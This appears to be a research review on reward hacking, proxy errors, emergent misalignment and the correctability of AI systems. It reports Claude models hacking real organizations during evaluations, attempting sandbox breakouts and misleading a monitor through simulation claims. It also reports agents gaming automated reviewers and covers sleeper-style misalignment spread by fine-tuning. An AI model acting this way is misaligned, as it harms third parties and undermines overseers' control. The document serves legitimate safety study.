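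The guarantee is also uninformative for any policy that does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. For every r between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A developer who followed the bound there would avoid reward hacking by keeping the base policy, but would miss the available improvement.

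### Testing the penalty

The bound suggests training on the proxy score minus a multiple of √χ² between the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. Ordinary training from human feedback penalizes the KL divergence between their action probabilities. For single answers, the two approaches differ only in the kind of divergence, and χ² is much more sensitive to outputs that were rare under the base policy. Over many steps, small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that, for a broad class of penalties based only on action probabilities, none can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

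Its experiments used Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, a chat model, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
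|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every task. The occupancy penalty recovered about 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose task but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the best policy is presumably very unlike the base policy. In the chat task, it did only slightly better than the usual KL penalty. The experimenters used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, so these results overstate how well all the penalties work.

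*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* asks what the worst true reward with correlation r would be, and trains the policy to do as well as possible against it. With G for the proxy gain and both gains in the same units as before, the worst case is:

true gain ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G² )

This is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than the earlier bound. In the three-output example, it equals the actual change in every row. But both bounds become positive when G exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the new one doesn't add to the policies that a developer can know are improvements.

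In tests on the same five kinds of task, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one. Part of the benefit came from estimating occupancy more carefully. Both methods train a second network to recognize behaviour that the base policy would rarely produce, and when that network had too little training, policies still reached situations the base policy had never visited. The correlation was still a guess, which the researchers made by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

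### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

These bounds cover the worst mistakes a proxy might contain. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how particular mistakes affect training with policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the paper's simplified model, the policy's score for an output changes during training at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

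An error in an output's proxy score is usually harmless if the score is below the average. Training will make that output rarer whether its score is slightly or much too low, and this matters only if the output was the best one.

Errors on very unlikely outputs are also harmless for a while, because their effect is weighted by their tiny probability. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and the probability below which errors are harmless shrinks exponentially as that amount grows. This is consistent with the tenfold dose, since a policy that stops training early may never reach that dose, while a perfect optimizer always will.

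An error in the proxy reward can even help. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1, and the policy initially produces the best output 0.1% of the time, the mediocre one 10%, and the others 89.9%. The average reward is about −0.82, so the best output's advantage (its reward minus the average) is 1.82 and the mediocre one's is 1.62. But the mediocre output is 100 times as likely, so training initially promotes it about 89 times as fast. The policy soon produces it most of the time, and the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output then has a small advantage and a tiny probability, so the policy learns it slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre output −1 would let the policy reach the best one much sooner.

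For the same reason, giving a middling score to a poor but likely output can stall training, even if the proxy correctly ranks the best output first. The researchers saw something similar when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for satisfying either could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. So a proxy that scores partial success accurately may be a worse training signal than a cruder one, depending on what the model can already do.

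### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that people or automatic checks have already ranked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them new, and measured how often each model picked the one correct answer out of four. Accuracy on this benchmark predicted results from best-of-N selection well, but it predicted results from reinforcement learning less reliably. Those results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

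That difference makes sense, because reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy than best-of-N selection can, and it responds to the size of the scores as well as their ranking. The difference also fits Gui and colleagues' finding that ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly the best predictor of where best-of-N selection goes wrong.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies were almost identical on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%). The researchers used each model to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other collapsed.

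Lai and colleagues attribute this to right answers for wrong reasons. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a reward model might correctly prefer a consoling reply, but because it has bullet points rather than because it is kind. A policy could then learn to write bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of the correct choices made by the reward model that led to the collapse had unsound reasons, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model. This is suggestive, but it comes from only one pair of reward models. The rates also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of unsound reasons was below 6%.

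Other comparisons also suggest that a reward model can score well on a fixed test without producing the best policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test but gave almost the same high reward to every answer in a group during training. When rewards are this similar, every advantage is close to zero and the policy learns little. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its rewards more and produced the best policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores generally tracked the quality of reward models, but a higher score did not always lead to a better chat model. Answers kept getting longer in training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

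Better benchmarks may predict outcomes more reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure instead. They stopped counting a wrong ranking as a mistake when every inferior answer scored below the policy's average, since training would make those answers rarer anyway. Across four language models and 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

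### Checking where the optimizer will go

These measures share the idea that an error should count in proportion to how often the optimized policy will encounter it. Tang and colleagues' bound and the χ² penalty both depend on how much more common each output becomes, and the revised accuracy measure ignores errors on outputs that the policy will stop producing after training. The maze with a falsely attractive spot showed that EPIC's weights on transitions raise the same issue. But what the optimized policy does depends on the proxy, including its errors, so developers don't know the right weights before they optimize.

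*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy trains, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chat. But reweighting can't help with cases the old comparisons never included, such as a tenfold dose.

The alternative is to choose new cases for people to judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that regret is at most proportional to the error on the judged cases times a coverage factor. This factor is large if optimization could make some output much more common than it was among those cases. To keep it small, they use a method they call envelope sampling. For each output, they find the highest probability it could reach if someone optimized any reward function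 within some distance of the current proxy. They then sample outputs in proportion to those probabilities.

The test used 58 trivia questions where the user insists on a wrong answer and the proxy rewards agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% afterwards. Correcting the proxy with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so provided no information about the flaw. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, about half of them on wrong answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling both the right and the wrong answer to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

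In a second test, a model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The researchers then revised the proxy using only eight labelled notes. After training, the share of the model's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight were ordinary notes, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

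Sampling from the fully optimized model instead would be simpler, but Dandapanthula and colleagues found that it works less well when the proxy overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. The most overrated outputs crowd the others out of the samples, and those others can become dominant once someone corrects the proxy's ratings of the first group.

Envelope sampling assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the proxy, which developers usually can't verify. It also requires correct labels. In the medical test, another AI model supplied the labels instead of physicians, and it could check each note against the conversation. If the labeller makes the same mistake as the proxy, sampling the right cases won't reveal it.

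## Do errors in trained models shrink, persist or spread?

Labelling well-chosen cases can correct a proxy, but only for situations that people can create and judge. Christiano's argument depends on errors shrinking under repeated correction, and Carlsmith's depends on safe behavior in training carrying over to situations where an AI could do great harm. Nobody can safely test the most dangerous of those situations, so the available evidence comes from arguments about what testing can reveal, models that researchers deliberately made worse or repaired, and a few real accidents.

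### The ship on the lake

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, December 2025) compares building corrigible AI to building a new kind of cargo ship. The builders can test the ship on a lake as often as they like, but they have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks, drag and trouble with certain loads show up on the lake, and the builders soon fix them. Further lake tests then reveal nothing new, but most of the difficult work remains. The builders still have to estimate the greatest stress ocean waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, and allow for salt, sea life and human error. If they had only changed the design until each leak stopped, without understanding why it leaked, they would have no hope of succeeding.

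An AI system tested in a laboratory controls little, has learned little since training and has not thought about how to improve itself. Gillen expects goals that no test revealed to emerge later, after the system has helped run ten large research projects, designed changes to itself that engineers approved, and thought hard about why it acts as it does. People, for instance, may keep up habits that please their parents until they examine those habits and find that they don't endorse them. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may stop doing so once they know more than the mentor.

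In the earlier model of correction, c is zero for a fault like this until conditions change, however skilled developers are at repairing the faults they can see. Repairs may also leave the cause of a fault in place. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but developers can't tell whether this removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test. If the cause is still there, they have lost their evidence of it.

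Gillen accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly and considers this route "near guaranteed to fail". He based this estimate on imagining how an intelligent system might work and looking for design changes that would pass every test but cause trouble later. He grants that this method could mislead him in either direction, because it encourages people to invent implausible faults and they can also miss real ones.

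Developers could keep testing and retraining the system as its situation slowly changes. Gillen answers that by then the system may be clever enough to recognize a test of corrigibility and pass it without being corrigible. Developers could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He doubts that this would give enough warning, because a system, like a person, may not know that a habit is holding it back until it starts to remove it. Today's models also plan ahead before they write a word, so a future model might consider the consequences of writing a thought down before doing so. He expects only limited help from the AI itself, because it would be guessing about the effects of unfamiliar conditions, just as its developers would.

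One commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice and report a fault as it began to develop. Gillen agreed that this was possible but thought most such changes happen quickly, as when someone examines a habit and rejects it at once. The commenter replied that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened developers to a pastor who sometimes manages to intervene.

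Dearnaley argued in the same discussion that a capable AI would do a growing share of the correcting itself by studying what people want. He added that safety engineers in every field extend their tests a little at a time. The shipbuilders, for example, could go to sea for half an hour on a calm day and then study the sensor readings. Gillen replied that the dangerous flaws are those the AI has no reason to regard as flaws, so an AI that corrects itself in this way was never the main worry. He also thinks developers lack the theory needed to predict from safe tests how an AI will behave in unsafe settings.

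The half hour at sea is still a good objection to drawing a sharp line between lake and ocean. That half hour helps if most faults give some sign before they do serious harm, but neither side has evidence of how often they do. The ship comparison shows how testing can fail, but not how likely it is to fail for AI, which depends on how training carries over to new conditions.

### Bad advice that spreads

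Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, can spread an error far beyond the subject of those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then gave each copy 44 test prompts and checked whether its answers showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In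 every field, training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. When a user wanted money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training strengthens a pattern the model already has. They looked for such a pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

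*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web documents most closely linked to these features included recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, training a model on bad advice may strengthen a whole character who gives bad advice, including that character's other behavior.

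The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. It also reports that pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the share to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training sooner. In a second test with medical data, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Larger models were more susceptible, so the low overall rate is less reassuring for the largest systems.

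Further training often seems to reverse misalignment caused by bad training examples. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) retrained three open models on good examples and found little misalignment afterwards in most cases, whether or not the good examples resembled the bad ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several quick ways to realign such models, but warns that bad actors can easily use narrow fine-tuning to misalign a model broadly.

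Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on these quick recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage*. They put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Some of the apparent repair may therefore have been a change of style. They also found that the misalignment itself was highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

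These experiments are evidence that an error can spread well beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. They are weaker evidence about small accidental errors, because most of the harmful datasets contain only bad answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good answers with bad ones, the result depended on the proportion of bad answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning.

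### From cheating to attacking

Developers often reward cheating by mistake, though they rarely train a model on bad advice that way. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in production training environments had generalized to wider misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased their model's deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make it broadly misaligned.

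A later experiment suggests how serious the wider misbehaviour could become. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. Anthropic gave the model a simulated hacking exercise with no honest solution, modelled on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. To get the answer, the model had to steal administrator credentials, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and use a leaked token to read private data. The instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The model still attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested ever did.

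The contrast makes reward hacking a plausible cause of more dangerous behaviour, and it is evidence that a model may not treat cheating on a test as a harmless special case. But the researchers chose training environments with known flaws, and they made the attack easy so that they could measure the model's willingness to attempt it. The 38% figure therefore doesn't estimate what would happen at a company that tries to find and remove such flaws.

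### Conduct on the real internet

The accidents of 2026 are closer to Gillen's storm, because the models met conditions their developers had not planned for. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth incident. In each evaluation, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to attack.

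- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter the company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted a user account.
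- An internal research model lost contact with its target, decided that the internet was a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognized a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It eventually broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it judged instead that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

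The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model settled on the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. It gave up the original route only when the evidence was unambiguous, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

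Clear instructions worked better, but their effect faded. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% if the model had taken three turns since reading it. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in about 69% of replays. A notice forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

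These results give Carlsmith's position mixed support. The models usually respected a boundary that somebody had just stated plainly, but they did not reliably work out that an attack was out of bounds. They were also doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the rates are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Lack of internet access was not the only thing keeping a model within bounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

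Gaps in the earlier tests support Gillen's argument. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults, but it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Readable reasoning was not a dependable safeguard. One monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was removed but only about 1% when it was included, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable.

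After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of them and tested older and newer models on the simulations. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. A model could solve the hacking exercise only by going outside the stated limits, and the coding tasks only by testing or breaking the boundary around its working environment.

| Claude model | Severely harmful act in hacking exercise | Attempt to break out during coding tasks |
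|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to break out became much rarer, apart from a rise with Mythos 5. Harmful acts in the hacking exercise showed no such decline, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed them at higher rates than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic is cautious about comparing models this finely, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm in the exercise only after correctly concluding that it was a simulation.

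Anthropic did not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it found that training on impossible tasks reduces it. Developers alter some training tasks to make them impossible, then reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning. More of this training lowered the average to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

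The company had tried an early set of these tasks on Mythos 5 but released a version trained without them, because it was unsure of the tasks' quality, had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and found that employees thought the version without them much more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake. The episode fits Wei Dai's point in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that correction leads towards what overseers currently prefer, which may not be what they would want on reflection.

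### Automating the repairs

When a fault is easy to measure, AI agents can now find ways to reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Separate checks rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

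For each fault, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance was closed on three to five safety benchmarks, then combined the results using a geometric mean. This penalizes uneven progress, so closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, not the 50% of an ordinary average. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy.

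For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents could not see, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized against a single benchmark, their results did not carry over, which is what one would expect if they were exploiting errors in that benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of easily repeated trials than of who has better ideas.

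A weaker model could also help correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. Both figures cover only the ten faults.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly could tamper with the evaluation.

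This is good evidence that known, measurable faults can shrink quickly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the faults might return. Neither the small models nor the emergently misaligned models had any means of resisting retraining, and Anthropic could stop or retrain Claude after the incidents. None of these results shows what happens near the edge of a basin of attraction, where a system is both disposed and able to avoid correction.

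Choosing which faults to study is harder to automate than reducing a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's choice 60% of the time. Other experts would match it an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would match it 50% of the time. No other leading model tested did clearly better than guessing.

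Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree too. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred. But the models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

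*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues' agents could learn from failure because a benchmark showed them when a method hadn't worked. Agents wouldn't get that feedback about a fault that appears only under new conditions unless someone first thought of the right test.
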